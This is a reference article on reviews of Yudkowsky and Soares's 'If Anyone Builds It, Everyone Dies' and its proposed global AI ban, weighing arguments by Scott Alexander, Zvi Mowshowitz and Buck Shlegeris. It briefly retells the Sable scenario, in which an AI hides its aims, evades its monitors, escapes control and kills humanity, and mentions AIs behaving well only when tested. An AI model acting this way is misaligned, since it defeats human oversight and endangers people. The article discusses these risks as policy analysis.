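# Reviewers' verdicts on the AI ban proposed in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

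## The book's argument for a single try and the ban it proposes

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than humans at essentially every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They conclude that nobody can build a superintelligence safely with today's methods, and that governments must therefore stop progress towards one everywhere, by treaty and, as a last resort, by force. Many reviewers, including people who work on AI safety, accept some version of the danger but reject the ban.

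In the first of the book's three parts, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous. Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. They do not write its goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will aim for once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its aims to differ from the intended ones, and expect an AI much smarter than humanity to pursue its aims at humanity's expense. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome for whoever builds superhuman AI. Alignment is the field that tries to prevent this by making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what its makers or humanity want.

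The middle part is a story, which SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells chapter by chapter. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a reasoning model with aims its makers never chose. Sable hides those aims, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and gathers money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI labour, and eventually everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible course of events, and their argument for the ban does not depend on its details.

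That argument is in the third part.

### One try

Chapter 10 argues that the makers of the first AI able to kill everyone must align it on the first try, because if they fail, nobody will be alive to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the time until such an AI arrives "Before" and the time from then on "After". In the first period, an AI with the wrong aims does limited damage, and its makers can study what went wrong and train another. The same mistake in the second period would kill everyone who could study it. All the successes of alignment research so far come from Before, and they are weaker evidence than they look, because an AI that could not have taken over has not shown how it behaves when it can.

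Nobody will announce when AI crosses a critical threshold. In the questions for chapter 13 in the book's online supplement, the authors flatly reject the proposal to wait and see, because nobody knows where those thresholds lie.

The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) defends the same argument at length, using cases from engineering and war. In one case, NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, gathered in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber on Earth would not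 have reproduced eleven months of slow leaking in zero gravity.

The essay uses Viking 1, an earlier Mars lander, to argue against relying on a built-in means of repair. Its engineers had foreseen trouble and given it a receiver for software updates. In November 1982 they sent an update to correct the battery's discharging, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. An AI company that plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving system faces a similar problem if the fault affects the mechanism for doing so.

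The third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began in 1929, based on lessons from the First World War. French commanders judged that a German army would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, and more probably a week. In 1940 it came through faster, and France fell. The essay's author uses this example to answer two common replies. One is that engineers will get many tries because they will meet many small failures along the way. French soldiers also fought many separate clashes with German soldiers, but this did not give France a second try at the war. It is a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole is recoverable because its parts are. The other reply, continuity, is that AI improves in steps small enough for lessons from weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones. Germany's battalions also crossed the border one after another, but France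 had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

All this is good evidence that single-try projects fail in ways their builders did not test for, but much weaker evidence that they always fail. Viking 1 operated on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade, and the essay's author grants that experience with earlier probes and a grasp of physics got the Mars Observer most of the way. The no-retries argument therefore sets a very high standard for whoever builds the first AI able to kill everyone, but it doesn't show how likely they are to meet it. To estimate that, Yudkowsky and Soares need to judge the people doing the work.

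### Alchemy

They give that judgement in chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science". *Resources for Chapter 11*, the opening page of the chapter's online supplement, lists its questions: how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence, what interpretability research (the attempt to read an AI's internals) can contribute, and whether people could hand the whole problem to an AI.

The supplement's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that AI companies' having half a dozen plans for keeping a superintelligence safe does not mean that one of them is likely to work. It compares the plans to those of alchemists in the year 1100, a large number of whom could also have offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. More plans would not have helped the alchemists, because they all lacked the knowledge of atomic physics that lets specialists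 today transmute tiny amounts of lead.

The book also describes what a mature field would look like. Its experts would have theories of how an AI's internal drives shift as it gets smarter, and would test rival theories against observations. They would know which parts of its cognition to watch and what each signal meant. The authors instead find people who propose to measure the outputs, people who hope the problem turns out to be easy, and people who intend to have AIs do the hard parts.

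Their example of measurement without theory is Titan, the submersible in which OceanGate took customers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges and cited them in answer to critics. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior management that monitoring would not be enough against a failure that could happen in milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

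AI researchers have readings of this kind too. In controlled experiments, they have sometimes induced current AIs to try to kill their operators, but they cannot tell how much of that behaviour is role-play and how much is strategy. The authors add that these readings may stop even if the underlying tendency remains, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well during it.

Lochridge and other experts foresaw the Titan's failure before any Titan had imploded, so one could object that the story undermines the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those experts worked in an engineering field mature enough for people to guess the fault in advance and identify it afterwards from the wreckage. If a superintelligence killed everyone and the world could somehow rewind by a week, they argue, researchers still would not know what the AI had been thinking. The reply is consistent,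 but it depends entirely on the claim that alignment research is immature, which an analogy can illustrate but not establish.

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* applies the same comparison to a more moderate proposal, in which a single international project builds superintelligence carefully while everyone else abstains. It argues that an alliance of alchemists does no better than a lone one. The authors also distrust the institution, whose head would have to refuse thousands of attractive research proposals, year after year, probably for decades. They recall that the Chernobyl operators went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on its fatal flight after three delays. They say they are less confident about institutions than about machines, which they have spent their careers on.

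### The thesis with and without its qualifier

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a short form of the book's thesis. The full version appears on *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the book's website that collects pledges for a demonstration in Washington. It holds that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then everyone on Earth will die.

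Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should build smarter-than-human AI eventually, though the short form, taken alone, sounds like a claim about any superintelligence. Because of the qualifier, a critic who points out that a safe superintelligence must be possible in principle has not contradicted them. The useful question about the long form is how far techniques and understanding will have changed by the time someone builds superintelligence. "Anything remotely like" is vague about how much change would be enough, and ten more years of interpretability research might or might not meet that standard.

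A note to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* grants that studying existing language models might one day let people design AIs deliberately instead of growing them by training. But the authors expect a partial understanding to come long before a full one, and to be good enough for building much more efficient AIs but too poor for aligning them. If they are right, the research that could make the qualifier obsolete also brings the dangerous moment nearer. This is why they want to halt AI development first.

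### The terms of the ban

In *Resources for Chapter 13*, the authors write that a long global halt to advanced AI development is "the only real path forward". They argue that it must be global because a law in one country would not stop people elsewhere from doing the work. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that it must also be broad, because if nobody can tell which advance will be the fatal one, preventing superintelligence for decades amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely. The authors call the details of their proposal first-draft ideas and say that they are not experts in international law.

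AI improves through better chips, through more chips running for longer, and through better algorithms. The ban addresses each.

**Chip production.** Only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can fabricate advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, one of the key tools for making them. The authors think even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. Inspectors at a few suppliers could therefore halt production and ensure that no one built a secret supply chain.

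Compute monitoring is the tracking and inspection of the specialised chips (GPUs) on which companies train large AI systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reported in 2025 that training a leading model took more than 100,000 such chips, each drawing about as much power as an average American home. Satellites can find a building large enough to hold that many chips, and hiding it inside a mountain would not help much. The book estimates that the diesel generators of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker, could power around 10,000 of the most advanced chips, burning roughly one tank truck of fuel a day. Powering 200,000 chips would take twenty truckloads a day.

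Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a far lower limit, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they concede that this has a downside but defend erring on the low side. They argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few people, each of whom would have needed at least $270,000 to buy nine of Nvidia's H100 chips, while one set too high would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, doubles the limit to sixteen. MIRI has since published a fuller draft agreement.

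Eight chips is less than a ten-thousandth of the number used in a leading training run. The authors' best evidence that states could detect violations (satellites, power lines and fuel trucks) applies to giant data centres, not to a cluster of nine chips, which draws as much power as nine houses. For small clusters, the regime depends on records of who bought which chips. This is one reason the authors want states to start tracking chips now, before many more are in circulation.

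The third prohibition covers research that makes AI training more efficient. The supplement's *Why a research ban? That seems extreme* says that a single 2017 paper set off the development of large language models by describing an algorithm that made training practical on specialised commercial hardware. The authors argue that another such advance could make it possible to train powerful AI on consumer machines. Measures to prevent superintelligence would then have to be onerous, and would fail sooner anyway. The draft treaty restricts research on topics including better training methods for frontier models, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and approaches to AI outside machine learning. The authors think a law could work because few people have the necessary skill, probably hundreds or low thousands, and most people do not want to break the law. They expect some to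 continue regardless, but more slowly.

Under the proposed ban, if a state builds large unmonitored data centres and will not stop, the signatories must be ready to destroy the data centres. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts limited military action, and even war if the other side chooses to escalate. The authors want the threat stated so plainly that nobody has to carry it out. As precedents, they cite eight decades of managing nuclear weapons and the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Except in emergencies, the draft treaty starts with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before allowing cyber operations, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. It forbids using these later measures for regime change or to take territory, but allows them against states that never signed or have withdrawn.

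Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades, and write that eighty years "might well be enough". They do not want it to be permanent, partly because they think a permanent ban would require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities. Their preferred way out is to use biotechnology to make adult humans considerably more intelligent, so that researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first try. They don't think people need to agree with this recommendation to support the ban.

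Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that most people would hardly notice what they lost under the ban. ChatGPT and self-driving cars could stay, and medical AI could get exemptions under supervision if it avoided dangerous generality. The exemptions depend on inspectors being able to tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones. Where they could not, they would switch the hardware off under the draft treaty.

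### Five steps from the danger to the ban

The following breakdown is this reference's own reconstruction. Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their argument.

1. A superintelligence that people build with present methods would be misaligned and lethal.
2. There is one try.
3. Work on weaker systems will not make the field ready in time.
4. Incremental measures, meaning steps short of a ban such as transparency rules, safety research, testing and limited slowdowns, cannot lower the risk enough.
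5. Governments can agree on a ban and enforce it at a lower cost than the danger.

The book's title refers to steps 1 and 2. If both are true, they imply by themselves only that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods. Several policies would meet that requirement. Companies could keep building weaker systems, learn from them, and go further only with better methods. Governments could license the largest training runs and stop them if a test showed something alarming. A ban on all progress, with inspectors for nine-chip clusters, follows only if policies like these would fail and the ban would work.

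Some simple notation helps to locate the gap. Let *m* be the probability that methods and understanding are still close to today's when someone builds the first superintelligence, and let *r* be the risk of extinction if they have become much better by then. By step 1, death is nearly certain in the first case, and by step 2 no later repair reduces the figure. Without a ban, and assuming that someone does build it, the risk is then about

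*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

Steps 1 and 2 don't settle the value of *m* or *r*. For illustration, the risk is at least 95 per cent if *m* is 0.95, but 19 per cent if *m* and *r* are both 0.1. A 19 per cent risk is still appalling, but it is a different problem and perhaps has a different best answer. Step 3 is the claim that ordinary research will not change the methods enough in time, so *m* stays high. Step 4 is the claim that no policy short of a ban will give the research what it lacks. It makes sense to ask whether a ban would do better, which is step 5, only after those two claims are established, and the answer must count the ban's own chance of failure and the wars it might start.

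The alchemy comparison supports step 3. Step 4 depends on step 3 and on the unknown thresholds. If researchers cannot read the warning signs, a rule to stop when they see one does little good. In a note to the draft treaty, the authors consider states that would rather take smaller steps first to keep the option of a shutdown open. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late. Even so, MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for such states. The authors' short answer is "maybe" on whether there will be warning shots, meaning smaller disasters that alert the world in time, and they advise preparing now.

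Step 5 depends on step 1 more than it may seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that states would sign the treaty, stay in it and help enforce it because their leaders do not want to die. For the same reason, North Korea has not used the nuclear weapons it built in violation of international law. This argument works if leaders regard building a superintelligence as suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it works less well otherwise, since a government that saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. They reply that the theory and evidence do not support such odds, and that a coalition of convinced great powers could deter the unconvinced. But the coalition's members would still have to be convinced that building a superintelligence was almost certain to kill them. A reviewer who puts the danger at 20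 per cent therefore disagrees with step 5 as well as step 1, because governments that shared that estimate would lack the motive the treaty depends on.

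## Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz on a ban that fits the authors' premises

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent, but says in his review that, given the authors' assumptions, the ban "seems like the level of response that's called for". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, but he does not endorse the ban. Both men recommend the book to general readers. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier cites them as examples of how safety advocates are tempted to embrace any book that draws attention to the risk, even when they are much less sure of its main premise. Their disagreements with the book are specific, however, and concern different steps of its argument.

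### Alexander's conditional verdict

In 2024, while making grants for AI safety, Alexander asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer groups with better credentials, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

He contrasts this with the view of most people in AI safety, himself included. They think there is a 5, 15 or 30 per cent chance that AI turns against humanity, and they also worry about milder outcomes, such as humans gradually fading into the background. They also see risks in delaying AI too long. For now they want to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help the more responsible ones (he names Anthropic) stay competitive, and pay for research into how AIs form goals and interpret commands. They would decide on next steps when dangerous AI is closer, easier to understand and more worrying to the public.

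Alexander estimates that MIRI puts the probability of extinction at around 95 to 99 per cent. He says MIRI sees incremental measures as being as inadequate as a hard hat against an asteroid, and does not expect a warning clear enough to be worth waiting for.

The words "given their assumptions" therefore cover the near-certainty of step 1 and also steps 3 and 4, that research will not be ready in time and that lesser policies cannot help enough. Anyone who grants all this is likely to find a drastic remedy reasonable, so the verdict is a smaller concession than it sounds. It is still a concession, because someone could think extinction nearly certain and also think a ban unenforceable. Alexander instead says the plan comes more or less from the playbook for nuclear weapons, and that he never doubted the major countries could run a decent arms control regime once they all agreed to, since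 they have done it several times. His doubt about step 5 is whether they would agree, not whether they could enforce a ban.

### What the Sable story assumes

Alexander's complaint about the book's story of Sable shows why he expects a lower risk. The plot depends on a new "parallel scaling" technique, which makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips. The company tests this by having Sable work on hard math problems using all the company's chips. During the test, Sable begins to think in an idiom that its monitors don't catch, and it plans its escape.

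Alexander calls the technique a deus ex machina. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but it moves the story from the world he expects, where many competing AIs improve over years, to the one MIRI expects, where a single AI flips from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. Alexander thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a technique likely, this is their real disagreement with more moderate people, and they should have spent more time justifying it. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except to rig the story in their favour.

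Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he worked on. Its AI becomes misaligned gradually during internal testing. The company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy because that makes economic sense. Developers in this scenario have a little time to examine their AIs and catch them as they start to become dangerous. Alexander suspects Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would waste that time. He also thinks they really do imagine an AI "waking up" too fast for anyone to notice. He admits that he has argued with them about this and still does not understand why they imagine it that way.

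This matters for the ban because a gradual approach weakens step 3. Researchers would have dangerous but beatable AIs to study, and safety rules would have time to take effect. But a gradual approach does not make the outcome safe. *AI 2027* itself ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as Rodriguez and Cox point out in a 2026 summary of the same team's later work.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander about the story. He thinks the argument doesn't depend on most of the story's details, and he notes that something like parallel scaling appeared in Google DeepMind's Deep Think after the authors had written the story. This is a fair answer to the charge that they invented a technology, but a weaker answer to the charge about the jump, because Deep Think did not turn a harmless product into an uncontrollable one overnight. AI companies go from small test runs to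 much larger ones, so some jump is ordinary, but Sable's is large, and no rival AI does anything important in the story. Mowshowitz himself lists Sable's lead over other systems among the "hard steps" that a critic could attack.

MIRI's Max Harms, who sides with the authors, seems to regard this kind of criticism as legitimate. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), he says Alexander's review did a reasonable job of probing the disagreements without losing track of the big picture.

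### Why people shrug at a 10 per cent catastrophe

Alexander thinks a sceptic has one reasonable argument. Smarter-than-human AI may take a long time to arrive, then a long time to spread through the economy, then longer still to overcome humans' initial advantages. If the delays add up to a century, alignment may have improved by then. But each delay is uncertain, and Alexander finds it hard to put the chance of the full nightmare scenario within the next decade below 5 to 10 per cent.

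Most people who dismiss the danger don't make that calculation. He thinks they reason that the claim would change everything if it were true, that it isn't obviously true, and that changing everything would be inconvenient.

He admits that he reasons this way too. Some people claim that sperm counts are falling so fast that in about twenty years couples will be unable to conceive naturally. Others expect an abrupt climate disaster, a collapse of the birth rate, the death of the insects that pollinate crops, or a political movement that ends liberal society. Each claim has a large literature for and against it, which a non-specialist is unlikely to read. Advocates of each can say that nobody should be more than 90 per cent confident that the claim is false. People watch, wait and perhaps change their minds if firmer evidence turns up.

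Alexander sees some merit in this habit, because without it humanity would have overturned its way of life dozens of times to prevent disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been far worse. But the habit also failed with Covid. Before the virus spread beyond China, the media reassured people that worries about it were speculative, and the United States was unprepared when it arrived.

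The overpopulation case counts against a ban more heavily than it counts against incremental measures. Alexander faults the response to overpopulation for being violent and illiberal, but sees nothing wrong with preparing for an apparent danger. An unnecessary ban could set back medical and economic progress by decades and possibly cause a war, while an unnecessary transparency rule would do little harm.

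But waiting is prudent only if the evidence arrives before the damage is final. Doctors would have many years to notice a fall in fertility. Covid killed millions, but the survivors could learn from it. If the no-retries argument is right, a superintelligence would leave no survivors to learn. Alexander accepts part of this point, saying that the nature of the problem makes it especially important to act beforehand rather than react afterwards. The record of false alarms is also a biased sample, since nobody could have recorded a case in which everyone died. And small risks add up. If there were ten independent threats, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 per cent, so ignoring them all would be a poor rule.

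The habit is therefore a reason to demand better evidence before accepting a drastic remedy, but whether that evidence will come in time depends on the dispute over steps 2 and 3. It probably will on Alexander's gradual picture, which makes it sensible to prepare and keep watching at a risk of 10 or 20 per cent, but it probably won't on the authors' picture. Alexander concludes that society underinvests in preventing catastrophes generally, and that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts do. He suggests that a more convincing case would focus less on why alignment is hard and more on why AI should be an exception to people's usual dismissal of such risks.

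### How governments would come to agree

Alexander presents his two criticisms of the book's policy chapters as matters of emphasis. He would have given less space to chip control and military strikes. Bad-faith critics love to say that Yudkowsky wants to start nuclear wars over data centres, and the book makes its section on strikes impossible to miss. Alexander would have said that the plan follows standard arms control practice, which requires states to at least bluff credibly about using force, and moved on. That may be good publicity advice, but the book calls for the strikes to go ahead even against a state that threatens nuclear retaliation. Readers need to know this to judge whether the ban would do less harm than the danger it is meant to prevent.

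His other, more serious criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares describe the inspection regime without explaining how the major powers would come to want one. He compares this to socialists debating which job each will have in the commune after the revolution.

The book offers an answer in its final chapter, which asks leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty. No country would have to stop alone. The aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing that none would be disadvantaged by stopping. The authors note that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, acknowledged the risks of superintelligence in October 2023. In the same month Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control, which they count as a weak signal. They ask journalists to investigate, and citizens to write to their representatives, vote, march and talk to people. They cite a 2025 poll in which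 60 per cent of British voters supported laws against creating superintelligence. They also report that a surprising number of elected officials have told them they see the danger but are afraid to say so.

This explains how worried officials could discover one another. If many of them already want a treaty and each thinks he is alone, a few public statements could change a lot. It explains less about how to persuade officials who aren't yet worried. The book claims that if people believed even "a sixteenth" of what its authors believe, there would be treaties within the month. If that means a sixteenth of their 98 per cent confidence, it is about 6 per cent, and Alexander has just explained why people dismiss a risk of that size.

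The authors also say that if everyone believed a quarter of what they believe, and knew that everyone else did too, people would walk into the street and shut down the data centres. A quarter of 98 per cent is just under 25 per cent, roughly the upper limit of Alexander's own estimate, and he mocked himself for spending his time in 2025 urging OpenAI to be 25 per cent more transparent. One blogger's behaviour doesn't show what a whole population would do if everyone knew that others shared the belief. Still, the claim is hard to reconcile with the book's online supplement, which concedes that a government might go ahead even if it saw a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

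Alexander finds some hope in public opinion. He says that more than two-thirds of Americans who have a view of AI are against it, and he wonders whether exactly the right book could turn this hostility into sudden political change. His reasons for the hostility include lost jobs, bad art, cheating students and water use. A ban on progress towards superintelligence would leave today's chatbots running and remove few of these grievances, so the anger may help Yudkowsky and Soares less than its size suggests.

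By April 2026 Alexander was mocking the way people argue about pausing AI. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with a supporter who wants America to negotiate a transparent and mutually enforceable pause with China. The opponent interrupts to object that America can't pause unilaterally.

Mowshowitz is more hopeful about China than many Americans are. He sees many signs that its government is open to coordination, and he thinks the United States is the biggest obstacle to a deal.

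### Mowshowitz's "probably"

Mowshowitz accepts much more of the argument. He agrees with the book's full thesis, including its qualifier about present conditions and current techniques, except that he would "add a 'probably' before 'dies'". He also accepts that a solution has to work on the first try, and he finds the comparison between AI companies and alchemists more or less fair.

In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz gives part of his reason for the "probably", a technical idea from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on the behaviour of language models. As Mowshowitz understands it, sufficiently clever training might produce an AI that tries to do what its makers should have meant. Such an AI would correct small errors in its own goals, so its makers could be less precise and still succeed on the first try. An improved version of whatever Anthropic did when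 it trained Claude Opus 3 might achieve this. Mowshowitz is not optimistic that anyone will manage it, or that current techniques allow it, but he can imagine worlds in which it works. He calls 98 per cent confidence in extinction extreme, though "a lot less absurd than 2%".

Despite these views, he does not support the ban in his review, because he is "not as sold that there is no other way". He wants governments to start work now on the ability to agree and enforce a treaty later, if they need one. He also wants more transparency, and more capacity within the state to judge whether a treaty is needed, when, and in what form. He thinks a unilateral pause now would not help.

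His hesitation does not seem to come from the practical difficulties. He believes states could monitor any hardware they chose if they all wanted to, although he doesn't know what they would do about consumer chips in the long term. He first thought the proposed limit of eight chips was insane, but then came to see the number as negotiable. He doubts the regime would be dystopian and says it would restrict people's freedom less in practice than Britain's Online Safety Act does, but he gives little evidence for the comparison.

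Mowshowitz disagrees with step 4. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he answers a critic who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should ask only for what is politically acceptable. He calls the choice "a math problem". If lesser measures barely change the outcome, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it is better to gamble on persuading people to do what would work. Mowshowitz believes lesser measures can make a bigger difference than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

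Let *p* be the risk without any new policy. Suppose a campaign for incremental measures would cut that risk by a fraction *f*, and the same effort put into the ban would raise its chance of adoption by *q*. If the ban would remove nearly all the risk, the incremental campaign reduces risk by *f* × *p* and the campaign for the ban by about *q* × *p*. With *p* at 80 per cent, *f* at 10 per cent and *q* at 2 per cent, those reductions are 8 and 1.6 percentage points. With *p* at 10 per cent, both are one-eighth as large, and the incremental campaign still removes more risk.

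A person's estimate of the danger therefore doesn't settle which campaign to join, but it still matters. A higher *p* makes the drawbacks of a ban easier to justify, and people with a very high *p* usually have it because they think alignment is extremely hard, which also implies a small *f*. Mowshowitz combines a high *p* with an *f* that he considers worth pursuing. His position is consistent and shows how a reader can accept most of steps 1 and 2 without supporting the ban.

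### A narrower prohibition

In the same piece, Mowshowitz advises people who share his view to work for lesser changes while saying they would support "the larger ask". Further on, though, he calls the book's demand "an extreme thing that I don't endorse".

In October 2025 Mowshowitz signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this would be done safely and controllably. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) he takes this to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He says that this is not a call to pause now or to stop building ordinary AIs. He had refused to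 sign the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months, and he complains that people have used that letter ever since to mock anyone who raises the danger.

Mowshowitz wants to prohibit the last step and have a treaty ready in case it is needed. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop every step because nobody can tell which will be the last. Mowshowitz's version works only if somebody can tell, yet he agrees with them that the point of no return is unknown. He adds that society may become too dependent on AI to turn back even before a superintelligence exists, and that the progress people call slow is still fast enough to leave only one chance.

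He puts his hope in the time before that shot. In *More Reactions* he expects some years in which AIs are somewhere between an ordinary person and an Einstein, and says that even months "can do a lot for you if you use them well". Better transparency and more capable officials would help people use that time. We can still only guess whether they would recognise the last step when they came to it. The book's main request suits him less well than its request that politicians who are not fully persuaded at least make it possible to slam on the brakes later.

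Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to the statement, arguing that any concrete version would look much less attractive. In particular, he could not see how existing research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander defended the statement by arguing that a vague statement of values lets people learn that others care, after which they can draft specific plans. He also asked why Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Alexander's argument for starting with a vague statement is close to the book's account of how governments might come to agree, which he had found too thin in his review.

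### What separates them

Alexander puts the existential risk below 25 per cent and Mowshowitz puts it above 50 per cent, but they also differ about what a given estimate requires. In *More Reactions*, Mowshowitz discusses a reviewer who put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and says that if he himself believed that, he would favour "not building the damn thing for a while", provided there was a way to do so. Alexander's estimate was similar when he reviewed the book, but he chose to lay a foundation and decide later. He gives more weight to the downsides of delay and to the record of false alarms. Mowshowitz seems to think that even a much lower estimate than his own would justify stopping, but he hesitates over whether a general halt is the only way.

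Alexander has since moved towards larger remedies. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he writes that regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting to things as they come up "won't be enough". The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China and delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep scaling up their AIs slowly and would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Rodriguez and Cox describe the central bargain as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), vouches for the authors' forecasting record.

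Plan A is milder than the book's ban, since it lets AI development continue and sets a target date for superintelligence. But it also depends on an agreement between rival powers, so it faces the question Alexander put to Yudkowsky and Soares. Events may have made that question a little easier to answer. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) says that a pause or slowdown now seems pretty likely after a string of incidents, above all the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This gives some support to Alexander's expectation that warnings would come while people could still act on them, although a change of mood among people who follow AI is much less than a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, did not claim to know how to persuade governments. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that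 probably wouldn't listen.

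## Buck Shlegeris on the gap between today's world and the world that builds superintelligence

Buck Shlegeris, like Mowshowitz, thinks measures short of a ban can do more good than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He traces the disagreement to a premise that he says the book hardly argues for. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use powerful AIs safely even if they are misaligned. He once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, and until about 2020 he made the case for AI risk in the way he understood them to make it.

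In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) calls the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best available explanation, for a general audience, of why AI might turn out misaligned. He found the third part, which makes the case for the ban, "pretty bad", and would probably tell people to skip it. He still recommends the book to lay readers, though he thinks its thesis is wrong, because he knows of nothing half as good for them.

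Shlegeris objects to the book's remedy, though not to the third part's general discussion of why engineering is hard without good feedback. People had told him that the online supplement describes the proposed limits on chips in more detail, but he thinks the limits are the wrong thing to campaign for regardless of the detail.

### The extra premise

Shlegeris is "quite sympathetic" to the thesis that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone. He complains that the book often states or implies its title claim without the qualifier about today's techniques, as if the two claims were the same. Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise to get from "this would happen if someone built it today" to "this will happen", and Shlegeris considers two candidates.

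Yudkowsky and Soares could claim that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, because it is coming very soon or because weaker AIs will change little before then. Shlegeris made this argument himself until he changed his mind about how fast AI would take off. He doubts the book relies on it, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will come and don't want to argue that weaker AIs will be unimportant.

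Shlegeris thinks the book's argument relies on the premise that changes in the world before superintelligence is built won't affect the outcome. Superintelligence might be decades away, and by then fairly powerful AIs might have been in use for years and researchers might have far more experience in getting AIs to do things. He calls this premise "tricky hypothesis 2", rejects it, and says the book contains almost nothing about it.

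In the notation of the first section, *m* is the probability that alignment methods are still close to today's, so the claim that the world will stay much the same makes *m* close to 1. The extra premise is that the risk stays high even if the world changes. That could be true if AI transforms every office while alignment methods stay poor, which leaves *m* high, or if the methods improve a lot but still aren't good enough, which makes *r* high. So Shlegeris has to show that the world will change in ways that improve alignment methods enough to lower the risk.

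His charge that the book says almost nothing about this is a little harsh, since the alchemy chapter argues that the field is very far from ready. But that chapter mostly gives evidence about where alignment research starts, and the extra premise is about how far it can get once researchers have much better AIs to study and work with.

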